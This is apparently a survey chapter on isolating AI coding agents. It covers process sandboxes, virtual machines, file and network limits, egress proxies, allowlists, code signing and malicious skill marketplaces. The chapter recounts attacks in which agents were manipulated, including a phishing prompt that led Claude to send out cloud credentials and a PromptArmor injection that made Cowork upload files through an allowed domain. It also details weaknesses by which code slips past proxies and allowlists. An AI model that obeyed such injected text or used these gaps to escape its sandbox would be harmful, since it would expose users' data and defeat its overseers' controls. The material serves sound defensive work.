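The products differed even more in maintenance than in architecture. The developers of the underlying isolation software usually released a fix on the day a flaw became public, but the products built on it sometimes took much longer to adopt the fix. Where Andronchik and Lokhmakov could measure the delay, it ranged from none to more than 471 days. The self-hosted version of E2B was installing a release of Firecracker, its microVM software, that E2B had not updated for 399 days. A low count of known flaws is weak evidence of security. The software under Microsandbox has no published vulnerabilities, but it has no public programme of automated testing to find them.

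The study assumes a single operator who runs untrusted code on a private server. It does not cover process sandboxes, the kind most coding agents ship with, or attacks that read secrets through processor timing.

Even strong isolation from the kernel does not control where data goes. *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (Geiger, 2026) illustrates this with two products that Red Hat tested together. Red Hat's containers inside virtual machines isolate kernel exploits but do not filter network traffic, while NVIDIA's OpenShell catches data theft but does not stop kernel exploits.

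### One command in a process sandbox

Suppose the catering assistant writes a short Python script to compare the invoice with the order and save the note in Accounts. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an open-source Linux sandbox for commands like this.

The agent runtime first sets a policy that lets the script read Python and the system libraries and read and write in Accounts, but not use the network. Sandlock converts every rule it can resolve in advance into a Landlock or seccomp rule, which the kernel enforces alone. Only decisions that depend on what the program does while running go to a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox.

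Sandlock then creates a child process, which loads the Landlock rules, installs the seccomp filter and waits. Once the supervisor is in place, the parent process signals the child, and the child becomes the Python program. Because the child gives up its rights before it runs any of the script, untrusted code never runs with the user's full access. None of these steps requires an administrator's password.

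Next, the script starts a second program to extract the text from the PDF invoice. Linux passes a process's restrictions on to all its descendants, which cannot remove them. So the PDF program, like the script, can write only to Accounts.

Suppose the invoice is malicious and the PDF program tries to change a start-up file in the user's home folder. The kernel checks the path against the rules, finds none that allows the change, blocks it and returns an error. The runtime can pass that error back to the model.

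Some requests are harder to check because the program can change them during the check. If the supervisor approved a network address and then let the program's own call continue, another part of the program could substitute a different address after the check. Sandlock avoids this by copying the address, checking the copy and making the connection itself. If it cannot check a request safely, it denies it. It also will not run on Linux kernels older than 6.12, which lack some of the restrictions it needs.

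### OpenAI's sandbox for Windows

Codex had no Windows sandbox in September 2025, so Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, including reads, or let Codex run everything without restrictions. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* explains why OpenAI's engineers rejected three existing Windows mechanisms.

AppContainer gives an application strong isolation if the developer knows in advance what the application will need. Nobody can know this for a coding agent, which runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and any other program the task seems to require. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine with its own desktop, can run almost anything. But Codex has to work on the user's real project with the user's installed tools, and the Home edition of Windows does not include Windows Sandbox.

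Windows integrity labels initially looked like a better option, but they would have exposed the project folder to programs unrelated to Codex. Windows can mark programs and files as low, medium or high integrity, and a low-integrity program cannot write to a medium-integrity file. OpenAI could have run Codex at low integrity and marked the project folder low as well, but then every other low-integrity program on the computer could also have written to the folder.

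OpenAI's first prototype instead used security identifiers, the labels for users and groups in Windows permission lists. An identifier does not have to belong to a real person, so the engineers created one called sandbox-write and gave it permission to write in the project folder. Codex then ran each command with a write-restricted token. A token records a process's identity and privileges, and with this type, Windows allows a write only if both the user and at least one identity on a restricted list have permission. The list contained sandbox-write, the current login session and the built-in group Everyone. A command could therefore write in the project folder and in any location where Everyone had write permission, but not in most of the user's other folders.

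The prototype's weakness was that it could not reliably block network access. Without administrator rights, Codex could not install firewall rules, so it set the usual configuration variables to a dead address and put dummy versions of some network programs ahead of the real ones. This stopped ordinary tools from connecting, but a program, whether harmless or malicious, could still connect if it ignored those variables and opened its own connection.

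Windows Firewall could have blocked both, but not for the sandboxed commands alone. Its rules can match a user, a program or a port, but not the extra identity in a restricted token. A rule for the user would have cut off the user's own programs, and a rule for Python would have cut off every Python script on the computer.

OpenAI therefore runs commands under separate user accounts, still with the write-restricted token. The setup program, which needs administrator approval, creates two local users for this, CodexSandboxOffline and CodexSandboxOnline, and a firewall rule that blocks all outgoing traffic from the offline one.

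Separate accounts created two further problems. A new Windows user cannot read another user's profile folder, so the setup program has to grant the sandbox accounts read access to that folder and to the main system folders. Codex also runs as the real user, and Windows did not let it reliably start a process with the sandbox user's restricted token. Codex now starts a small helper program as the sandbox user, and the helper creates the restricted token and launches the command.

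The Windows sandbox is about as strong as those on macOS and Linux, and it has the same basic limits. Commands can read most of what the user can read, and they share the host's kernel. Changing the policy is slower than on macOS because Windows restricts writing through permissions on real folders and may have to update many of them.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different kind of isolation in each of three products, depending largely on who the user is. It runs code from claude.ai in temporary containers isolated with gVisor. These containers are on Anthropic's own servers, so the isolation is meant to protect the company's infrastructure and keep customers separate from one another. This design makes the agent less capable and leaves it without a lasting workspace.

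Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux as sandboxes. These add little delay and let the agent work in the developer's real project. They also rely on the developer to judge a shell command whenever the agent asks to go outside the sandbox.

Claude Cowork is a desktop agent for general office work, and most of its users cannot be expected to make that judgement. Anthropic therefore wanted a boundary that users need no expertise to maintain, and it used a full virtual machine, with Apple's hypervisor on macOS and Microsoft's on Windows. The guest can access only two folders on the disk, the one the user selects and Claude's settings folder. Two of Cowork's six isolation mechanisms operate outside the guest kernel, so they would still hold if the agent gained full control of the guest. Anthropic kept the four inside the guest kernel simple.

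### Why Cowork's agent loop left the virtual machine

In Cowork's first version, the whole agent loop ran inside the virtual machine as an ordinary Linux user. This had a security advantage over Claude Code, which has a privileged process outside its sandbox that decides whether to sandbox each command. A persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's approval can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox. Cowork had no outer process that could make such exceptions.

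Running the agent loop inside the virtual machine was also fragile, since any failure during startup made the whole product unusable. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and kept code execution in the guest, so Claude could still answer the user and help diagnose the fault.

Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still limits the files and network connections available to any code the agent runs. This reasoning is convincing for the code but less so for the loop, because a flaw in the software that assembles the model's input or handles its requests is now a flaw in a program on the user's computer.

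Another argument for keeping the loop outside the sandbox is security. Willison considered both arrangements for a set of prototypes and chose to run the agent on the host and send its commands to a separate sandbox. An agent inside its own sandbox can modify itself or its immediate surroundings, and the boundary is easier to define and audit when the agent is outside. The protection depends on sending every action across that boundary, so in Willison's example with the coding agent Pi, the user switches off Pi's built-in tools and replaces them with sandboxed ones.

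Anthropic also moved Cowork's local connectors to the host. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit, could break when the guest was updated, and could not run at all if they worked with a database or another program on the host. This move has a clearer drawback than moving the loop did. A local connector now has the same access as any other program the user installs, and the virtual machine does not limit what it does when the model calls it. Anthropic leaves administrators to decide which local connectors to allow.

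The part that stayed inside the virtual machine is hard for companies to monitor. Many use endpoint detection software, which watches the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. Cowork's virtual machine appears to this software as a single process, and the software cannot inspect the programs inside. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

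### Controlling access to files

By default, Codex and Claude Code let commands read almost the whole disk but write only in the project folder. This protects files from damage much better than from disclosure. If the catering assistant worked this way, its script could read the owner's tax records but not alter them, and keeping them secret would depend on blocking the network. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code says that a sandbox needs to limit both file access and network access. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's login keys, and one that could write anywhere could change system files to regain network access.

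Both products let the user close off more of the disk. Claude Code can block reads from the whole home folder except the current project. Codex can block reads of particular files, or of all files whose names match a pattern, and still edit the rest. In a virtual machine, by contrast, nothing on the host is visible until someone mounts a host folder, which means making it appear inside the guest.

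Cowork offers three ways to mount a folder: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The last would suit the Accounts folder, where the assistant needs to add notes but has no reason to remove records. It would stop the assistant from deleting a year of files in the "tidy up" accident. An agent that can write to a file may still be able to replace its contents, so this mode is not a substitute for a backup.

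A symbolic link is a file that points to another location, so a link inside a permitted folder can lead outside it. Anthropic warns that software has to find a link's real destination before checking whether the path is permitted.

Some folders need protection even inside a writable project. In OpenAI's Windows prototype, sandboxed commands could not write to .git, .codex or .agents. The .git folder can contain scripts that run when the developer next uses Git, and the other two affect how the agent behaves. A sandboxed command that changed them could therefore have effects later, outside the sandbox. Users may not notice such changes. A writer on Docker's blog describes reviewing an agent's results without checking each file, and admits they would not have noticed a modified Git script.

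Sandlock can also make file changes reversible. It diverts a program's writes to a separate layer and combines that layer with the original files whenever the program reads, so the program reads its own changes. When the command ends, the runtime can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. A dry run shows the changes without applying them. This protects against commands that damage files by mistake better than a no-delete mode does, as long as someone examines the result before accepting it. It cannot undo network actions, such as sending an email. Wang and Zheng suggest that a future version could hold outgoing web requests until the user accepts the file changes.

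### What product sandboxes leave outside

A sandbox may cover less of an agent than its users assume. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not the built-in tools that read and edit files, which rely on a separate permission system. When Claude controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop. According to OpenAI, Codex's sandbox covers both its built-in file operations and the commands it launches. Li and colleagues found that a limit on writing in Gemini CLI applied to the file tool but not to the shell.

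Connectors usually run as separate programs, so they do not inherit the limits on shell commands, but users can sandbox them separately. Anthropic has released its sandbox as an open-source package that can wrap a local connector, and *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example of sandboxing an MCP server with Codex's own command. Wang and Zheng propose a finer division, in which a connector starts a new restricted process for each tool call and gives each tool its own policy.

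Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code from a project run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, the project's settings file defined a hook, which is a command that the runtime executes automatically at a set point, such as the start of a session. Claude Code ran the hook during start-up. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before it reads or executes project settings.

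Product sandboxes also have deliberate exceptions. Some programs, including Docker, do not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and users can list them to run outside it. When the sandbox blocks a command, the model may ask to retry it outside the sandbox. The request goes through the usual permission check, and a setting can disable these retries. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default displays a warning and runs commands without a sandbox. Users and administrators can configure it to stop instead. Sandlock refuses to run in that situation, which is safer.

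Programs on the same computer often communicate through local channels called sockets, and allowing a command to connect to even one of them can undo the file limits. For example, Anthropic warns that access to Docker's socket effectively gives a command access to the host.

In September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reported a test of Claude Code's sandbox, an open-source sandbox called nono and two of TNG's own tools. TNG placed a file of access keys in a mock project and tried six types of attack. None of the four blocked every attack, but TNG considered each better than no sandbox.

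### The cost of isolation

Agents run many short commands, often dozens in a minute, so start-up delays add up. Wang and Zheng give approximate start-up times of 6 milliseconds for Sandlock, 30 for bubblewrap and similar tools, 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker containers. Their own benchmarks cover only Sandlock and Docker. On a workstation with 8 GB of memory, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command, and Docker took 44 times as long as Sandlock from start to finish. The comparison overstates Sandlock's advantage if a product keeps one container open for a whole session, because the container then starts only once.

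Once a program is running, the overhead can be very small. In the same tests, the database Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, which is within the normal variation between runs. In Docker, it reached about 76% of the unsandboxed rate. When Sandlock's supervisor had to check every network message, a round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20. The extra 35 microseconds would hardly matter to an agent that waits at least a tenth of a second for each reply from its model.

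Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of Sandlock's protection. Sandlock refused reads, writes and connections outside the policy, allowed those inside it, and enforced its limits on memory and the number of processes. These checks show that the rules take effect, but they did not include attempts to defeat them. Wang and Zheng do not claim that Sandlock withstands flaws in the host's kernel, and they recommend a microVM where hostile users share a machine.

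### How many people use a sandbox

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports an online survey in which most users of coding agents did not run them in a sandbox. Of the 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38%) currently used a sandbox, seven had stopped, and 35 had never used one. Of those 35, 60% had not considered it, and about a quarter thought the benefit was not worth the effort.

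Prasakis recruited respondents through a professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and student channels at Georgia Tech, and treats the results as an informal signal. A third of the respondents worked in security, so the general public may use sandboxes even less. But some respondents may have had a sandbox without knowing it, because 26 of the 68 used Codex, which turns one on by default. The survey is therefore better evidence of how many people deliberately use sandboxes than of how many agents run without restrictions.

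The 33 current and former sandbox users reported mostly practical difficulties. Eight had trouble with networking, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Another common complaint was having to set up their tools and logins again. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty.

SideKernel is Prasakis's attempt to remove these obstacles on macOS. It runs Claude Code in a microVM, built on Apple's virtualization framework with a small Linux kernel. One command starts the virtual machine and mounts the current folder. If the agent requests another file from the host, the user must approve the request in a prompt outside the sandbox. Claude's skills and settings carry over automatically, and a save command preserves installed packages for later sessions.

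This convenience carries some risk, most of which Prasakis openly accepts. The agent can edit or destroy anything in the mounted folder. SideKernel also automatically makes network services inside the guest available on the host, so a hostile agent could offer the user a malicious one. Saving the environment can preserve harmful changes along with useful ones.

To compare SideKernel with other microVM sandboxes for the Mac, Prasakis wrote 23 tests based on the survey's three main complaints. A product passed a test if it had a built-in way to do the task. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, while Microsandbox, SmolVM and Shuru each passed 12. SideKernel did best on file sharing. Docker Sandboxes did best on networking, where SideKernel could not restrict the agent to a list of destinations chosen by the user. Prasakis designed the tests and also developed one of the products.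 No test involved an attempt to escape, so the scores indicate how convenient the sandboxes are to use but not how well they contain an agent.

Buyers are still choosing between quite different kinds of protection. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, November 2026), written for Kudelski Security, compares nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell. Nono relies on Seatbelt or Landlock, and OpenShell combines Landlock with seccomp, according to NVIDIA's *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent* (2026). Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox use microVMs. Some organizations have begun to set their own rules. OpenAI requires its staff to keep Codex in a mode that is read-only or limits writing to the workspace. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* describes a provisional trial, with no agreed standard yet.

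## Blocking network access by default

If file limits don't keep an agent from reading a secret, network limits can still keep that secret from leaving the machine. Claude Code's default settings rely heavily on network limits. When a user turns on its sandbox, the list of permitted domains starts empty. But according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, commands can still read most of the disk, including the files that usually hold login keys and Amazon cloud credentials. They also inherit any secrets in Claude Code's environment variables. A single overly broad network rule could expose all of these secrets.

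Network limits in turn depend on file limits. Claude Code lets users turn off the file limits and keep the network ones, but a command can then widen its own access by changing a shell's start-up script. Anthropic warns that locking the list of domains reduces but does not remove this risk, because the lock applies only to commands inside the sandbox.

### A theft that the user requested

Both limits were missing in Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026. An employee pasted in a researcher's harmful prompt, and Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Every run used the same prompt, so the result shows how reliably that prompt worked, but not how often such attacks succeed in general.

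Better defences in the model would probably not have helped much, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic believes a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. An approval prompt would have gone to the employee the researcher had just deceived.

File and network limits work even if nobody notices the deception. Claude could not have sent the credentials if the sandbox had hidden them or the network had blocked the connection. The network rule has to block unfamiliar destinations outright, though, because many proxies let the user approve them, and an employee who trusted the prompt might well have done so.

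### One request through a default-deny network

Suppose the catering assistant's script needs a library for reading PDF invoices, and Claude Code tries to install it from PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. The installer has no direct route to the internet. On Linux, it runs in a separate network environment with no connection to the user's network. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks every connection except to a proxy, a program that makes connections for other programs. Claude Code runs this proxy on the same computer but outside the sandbox.

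Environment variables direct programs to the proxy. The installer uses them and requests a connection to pypi.org through the proxy. A program that ignores them fails to connect because the direct route is blocked. OpenAI's first Windows prototype used similar variables but left the direct route open, so Wiesen called its network protection "advisory".

The proxy checks the requested domain against its lists of allowed and denied domains. If the domain is allowed, the proxy looks up its IP address. It refuses the connection if the domain leads only to a local address, such as the user's own machine or the internal address where cloud servers obtain credentials. Otherwise, it forwards the request and passes back the reply. Without the address check, whoever controls an allowed domain could point it at a private service on the user's computer. Claude Code's proxy lacked this check before version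 2.1.284.

If the domain is on neither list, the connection waits for a decision. In an ordinary session, the user can allow the domain for that session or permanently. In auto mode, where a classifier replaces most approvals, Claude lists the hosts that each command needs. The classifier reviews that list with the command, and its approval expires when the command ends. Users and administrators can also choose a strict allowlist, which makes the proxy refuse every unlisted domain without a prompt. This setting matters most in the mode that skips permission prompts, because the proxy there lets unlisted domains through, even if the allowlist is empty, unless the strict setting or an administrator's lock is on.

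*Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training models by reinforcement learning, describes a proxy that returns an error explaining why it blocked a request, so that tools fail immediately instead of hanging.

Some programs cannot work through this kind of proxy. Most database drivers and plain SSH, a protocol for remote logins, ignore the proxy variables. Traffic that does not use TCP, the internet's usual protocol for reliable connections, cannot leave Claude Code's sandbox. Users can exempt a program from the sandbox, but the program then has the user's full access to files and no network limits.

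Domain name lookups also need control, because the requested name is sent to outside servers and can carry data. The sandboxes described in Docker's *Isolation layers* use an internal lookup service that applies the network policy.

The proxy can also filter only the traffic that passes through it. Claude Code's allowed domains do not limit its built-in tool for fetching web pages, which follows separate permission rules. Local connectors run outside the sandbox in both Claude Code and Docker's product. An empty allowlist therefore does not take the agent offline. Pirch and colleagues recommend applying the same limits to browsing, email, messaging, shell commands and skills, but found that only some agents filtered network traffic at all.

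### Addresses, names and contents

| What the filter checks | What it cannot see |
|---|---|
| Numerical address and port | Which of several services behind a shared address receives the data |
| Domain name | The account, the page and the data inside an encrypted connection |
| Content of the request | Whether text in a permitted request is confidential |

An ordinary firewall can filter by address, but *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, reports that administrators have to keep updating the rules because large services rotate their addresses. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) therefore requires rules that follow domain names in its design for Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines. The agent can reach only the name-lookup service, an internal gateway and one model provider, and its sandboxes usually have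 no outside access. Address rules are also too coarse. Wang and Zheng point out that an address an agent needs for a legitimate service may also lead to endpoints that an attacker controls.

Filtering by name is easier to maintain, but the proxy has to rely on the name the program supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may therefore be able to reach hosts outside the list. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a test system for coding agents in which the proxy makes this harder by rejecting a connection if the server name in the encrypted handshake differs from the name requested.

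A domain name can also resolve to a public address when the proxy checks it and to a private one a moment later. Codex checks names before connecting, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says this only reduces the risk. Sandlock looks up each permitted name once, at the start, and uses that address throughout. Its rules therefore cannot cover all the subdomains of a site, since each name needs a definite address.

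To filter encrypted requests by content, the proxy has to decrypt them, apply its rules and send the allowed ones to the destination over a new encrypted connection. The rules can then refer to the path and the type of request. Programs in the sandbox have to trust the proxy's own certificate. In *Avalon-M1*, some training environments could download models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but not datasets.

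Docker's proxy decrypts encrypted connections by default, partly to add access keys that the sandbox never holds, but Docker's *Network policies* describes a filter that restricts domains and does not inspect content. Some programs accept only their own service's certificate, so they fail when the proxy decrypts their connections. Docker lets users exempt these destinations from decryption, and the proxy then checks only the domain and port.

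Even a proxy that inspects all traffic can miss confidential data in a permitted request. If an agent is allowed to post bug reports, the proxy can check the site, path and format, but a confidential sentence in the report is hard to distinguish from any other sentence.

### The Codex and Docker defaults

Codex commands have no network access by default. One setting turns on unrestricted access, and a separate setting, also off by default, starts a proxy that filters traffic by domain. A user who turns on the network to install a package but forgets the proxy therefore has no filter. If both are on, commands can reach nothing until the user adds allowed domains, and a denied domain stays blocked even if another rule allows it.

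OpenAI uses a tighter policy for its own staff (OpenAI, 2026). The proxy allows expected destinations, such as OpenAI's domains and Microsoft's login page. It blocks pastebin.com, where anyone can post text, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Codex can also log the proxy's decisions, which helps the security team investigate unusual behaviour.

By default, an earlier, experimental version of Docker's sandboxes could reach the whole public internet, and the proxy blocked only private networks and local services. The current default, described in Docker's *Default security posture*, blocks all outgoing TCP connections unless a rule allows them. The rules come from one of three presets in Docker's *Local policy*. Open allows everything, while Balanced allows common development sites and blocks the rest. Locked Down blocks even the model's provider, so the agent cannot work until the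 user adds that domain.

Other products still allow network access by default. Vercel's hosted sandboxes start with unrestricted access to the public internet, though users can tighten the policy while a sandbox is running. NanoClaw, a personal agent that runs in containers, also has normal internet access unless the user turns on a lockdown that allows outbound traffic only through a single gateway.

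### The leak through an approved domain

In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor showed that files could leave Claude Cowork through a domain on its allowlist, as Willison reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026). The list included api.anthropic.com because Cowork has to reach Anthropic's models, but that domain also stores files for Anthropic's customers. A malicious document in the user's folder tricked Claude into uploading other files from that folder to an account the attacker controlled.

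The attack did not break out of the virtual machine, and the proxy correctly recognized an approved destination, but nothing checked whose account would receive the files. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported on 16 January that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine.

Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a grant of capability, because allowing an agent to contact a domain also allows it to use every function available there. Anthropic had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but the entry for api.anthropic.com had allowed Cowork to upload files to any Anthropic account.

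To fix this, a new proxy inside each Cowork virtual machine intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry that machine's session token, a temporary credential tied to the user's session. The proxy therefore rejects requests made with an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its own servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. But code that gained full control of the virtual machine could probably tamper with the proxy, which would be much harder if the proxy ran on the host. Anthropic also observes that the allowlist proxy it built itself was the part that failed, while the widely used isolation software in its products had been dependable.

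The repair covers one destination, and other entries on an allowlist need their own checks. By default, the relay in *Who Grades the Agent?* sends the model's provider only requests for the model's output. This blocks file storage on a shared account and tools that the provider hosts, such as web search, whose traffic would leave from the provider's servers without passing through the local proxy. Similarly, the cloud version of Claude Code in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* uses a proxy that checks the repository and branch before sending changes to GitHub.

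Even a short list of allowed domains can give an agent broad access. In *Caging the Agents*, the operations agents may contact only three domains, which belong to Anthropic, Slack and Telegram. The paper concludes that an agent cannot reach arbitrary webhooks, which are web addresses that accept automated messages. But the Slack domain accepts such messages for every Slack customer, and the Telegram domain serves every Telegram bot, so a domain rule cannot confine messages to the company's own channels.

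### Why allowlists grow

An agent needs access to many domains to do useful work. A coding agent may install packages from several repositories, some of which host their files on a second domain. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents in restricted environments, uses a fixed list of 205 allowed domains, adapted from Anthropic's default list for Claude Code on the web. The list includes GitHub's container registry, where anyone with an account can publish.

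Docker's Balanced preset allows access to model providers, package managers, code hosts, container registries and common cloud services. Since version 0.35.0, it has also allowed all of Azure Blob Storage, where any Microsoft cloud customer can rent space. Docker warns that some default entries are very broad. One covers every subdomain of googleapis.com, which includes many services unrelated to AI. Docker advises users to remove the entries they don't need, but few are likely to do so, because unneeded entries don't cause the visible failures that missing ones do.

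Even a package repository may give an agent access to more than its allowlist entry suggests. *Avalon-M1* describes training a model on coding tasks from public projects without letting it download later versions of those projects. The public package service for the Go programming language could supply any later version, and copies of the projects were also available under other owners. The researchers therefore had to block every path to each project and its copies before they allowed the service.

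Administrators can base the list of allowed destinations on the connections an agent makes during a trial. Imam (2026), in *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress*, describes a Microsoft service in which they first run a policy in audit mode to observe these connections, then enforce it. But the audit doesn't show which connections the agent needed. If the agent made a harmful connection during the trial, an administrator who copied the record without reviewing it would permanently approve that destination.

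The University of Cambridge instead relies on colleagues to notice new domains. Its trial starts from Docker's Balanced preset, and each project keeps its additional domains in a file beside the code. Engineers add a domain by proposing a change to that file, which another person sees, so additions don't accumulate unnoticed on one engineer's computer.

Research offers little guidance on how long a list of allowed destinations can be before it stops protecting much. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, includes only one paper in its category for controls on outgoing traffic.

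### Network access for part of the task

Many coding tasks need the network mainly at the start. The cloud version of Codex therefore works in two phases. During setup, it can use the network to install dependencies and can read any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

*VulnBump* (2026), a benchmark for replacing vulnerable software packages, allows more network access. It installs each project's dependencies beforehand and keeps package repositories reachable, in one case through a cache. It blocks GitHub to stop agents from finding the published fix, but exempts two projects because they fetch files from GitHub during setup.

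Software can also make the switch between phases. Sandlock can detect that a package installation has ended and the tests have begun, then revoke network access without restarting the program. Wang and Zheng treat the detection only as a signal, because hostile code can disguise which program is running. The protection comes from the revocation, which lasts for the rest of the run. In *Avalon-M1*, the command that changes a sandbox's network policy does not finish until the new policy is in force, so a controller that waits for it cannot start the next phase under the old rules.

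Setup is still vulnerable to malicious packages, because installing a package often runs code written by its author, and in Codex cloud both the network and the secrets are available during installation. A malicious package could steal the secrets before the agent has done anything. The offline phase is also inconvenient, because an agent that discovers halfway through that it needs another package cannot download it.

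Developers can also split a task into programs with different limits. Wang and Zheng recommend this because a legitimate step often needs private data, untrusted content and outside communication together, and limits on a single sandbox cannot separate them. In Sandlock, one program can read private data without network access and pass its result to a second program that has network access. The second program cannot read the original data, but it can send out whatever the first one passes on.

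Research and browsing need the network throughout. By default, Codex runs web searches against an index of stored pages that OpenAI maintains, instead of fetching live pages. Site owners then receive no requests from the agent, so they cannot receive the user's data that way. OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted, because a stored page can contain an injection. The index also cannot help with the catering assistant's main task, because the order page is available only through the user's login.

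## Signed code and the origin of skills and connectors

A malicious package can do damage during installation, before the agent starts work. Operating systems reduce that risk by checking, before they run a program, who issued it and whether anyone has altered it since. Developers can apply the same check to skills and connectors, but it covers less of an agent's behaviour than of an ordinary program's, because an agent takes many of its directions from text.

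### How code signing works

Suppose the owner of the catering assistant downloads a program that extracts text from PDF invoices. The program's publisher has two mathematically linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that anyone may have. A certificate authority, an organization that operating-system makers trust to check identities, has confirmed the publisher's name and issued a certificate that ties the name to the public key.

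Before releasing the program m, the publisher computes its hash H(m), a short number of fixed length. Changing a single byte of the program gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build another program with the same one. The publisher then uses the private key sk to make a signature,

s = Sign(sk, H(m))

and ships the program together with the signature and the certificate. The owner's computer receives a file m′, which may or may not be the original. The operating system hashes it, takes the public key pk from the certificate and computes

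Verify(pk, H(m′), s)

The signature check succeeds only if the file has not changed and the signature came from the matching private key. The system also checks that a chain of signatures links the certificate to an authority on its built-in list, that the certificate was in date when the publisher signed, and that nobody has revoked it. If any of these checks fails, the system can refuse to start the program.

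### Notarization, application control and revocation

Apple adds a malware scan to the signature. A developer who distributes Mac software outside the App Store signs it with a certificate from Apple and uploads it to Apple's notary service, which looks for malicious content and signing errors. If the service finds neither, it issues a ticket. When a user first opens the downloaded program, macOS's Gatekeeper feature looks for that ticket, attached to the program or on Apple's servers. The scan is automatic, so no person at Apple judges what the program is for. Gatekeeper also relies on a mark that browsers and mail programs attach to downloads, and a program that an agent fetches from a shell may lack that mark.

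On Windows, App Control for Business lets an administrator specify which programs may run by publisher, file or folder, and Windows blocks the rest. This default-deny policy takes the decision away from the user, who may have just been deceived by a phishing email.

Application control has a gap where an approved program runs scripts. PowerShell, the Windows command shell, works with App Control to restrict scripts that the policy does not cover. Many other interpreters, including the usual builds of Python, do not, so a policy that allows Python in effect allows every Python script. An agent runtime widens this gap because the operating system treats it as one approved program and treats a skill as a document that the program opens.

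If someone steals a publisher's private key, or the publisher turns out to distribute malware, the authority that issued the publisher's certificate can revoke it. Computers check for revoked certificates using a published list or an online query. Apple can also withdraw the ticket for a single program. Revocation prevents future launches but does not recover stolen files. A computer that cannot reach the revocation service must either block legitimate programs or risk starting a revoked one, and many systems let the program start.

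### Signing, pinning and manifests for agents

A local connector is an ordinary program, so its publisher can sign it like any other. A skill's publisher can also hash and sign the skill's files.

Pinning keeps an installation on a version that someone has reviewed. Pinning to a version number works only if the registry never replaces the files behind that number, whereas pinning to a hash detects any replacement. Developers already pin ordinary software packages this way and can do the same with local skills and connectors, but a pinned skill also misses fixes. Zou and colleagues observe that operators who cannot verify third-party skills resort to frozen versions and strict lists of approved skills, which prevents these operators from using open marketplaces.

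A registry can also verify its publishers. The official MCP Registry, which opened in preview in September 2025, ties each connector's name to a GitHub account or internet domain that the publisher has shown it controls. This makes it harder to impersonate a well-known company, but it does not stop a dishonest publisher from registering under its own name. The registry also leaves code scanning to others.

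A manifest is a file in which a package declares the permissions it needs. If the publisher's signature covers the manifest, nobody can add permissions undetected on the way to the user, though the runtime still has to enforce the list. Most of this is still only a recommendation. Pirch and colleagues suggest writing skills in a declarative format or a restricted language, which would make their permissions easier to analyse and hidden behaviour harder to include.

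AgentKernel, an agent operating system proposed by Zou and colleagues, is more ambitious. It would give each agent a cryptographic identity that binds together who built it, what code it runs and who authorized its deployment. A remote registry would enrol agents and issue their credentials, and a kernel on the local machine would mediate what they do. Other agents could then verify an agent's identity instead of accepting the name it gives itself.

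Checking a tool at installation is also not enough if the program behind its name can change later. Pirch and colleagues found that NemoClaw, despite its sandbox, still allowed arbitrary tools to be registered and trusted ones to be redirected to untrusted programs. A runtime could prevent this by storing a hash of each approved tool and checking the tool against it before every call.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

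Several security firms examined ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace for skills, in early February 2026. In an audit dated 1 February, Koi Security reviewed all 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones (12%), 335 of them from one campaign, according to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files with many antivirus engines, reported a day later in *From Automation to Infection* (2026) that hundreds of the more than 3,016 skills it had analysed showed malicious characteristics. Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

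The totals are a poor guide to the number of attackers. One ClawHub account had published 314 of the skills that VirusTotal examined, and all 314 were malicious. This supports verifying publishers, since banning one account or revoking one certificate could remove hundreds of skills at once. Bans and revocations would help much less if the same person could open a new account in a few minutes. VirusTotal also flagged many skills that were carelessly written but not malicious, with secrets in the code or excessive permissions, and a signature from an honest publisher would not have made those safe.

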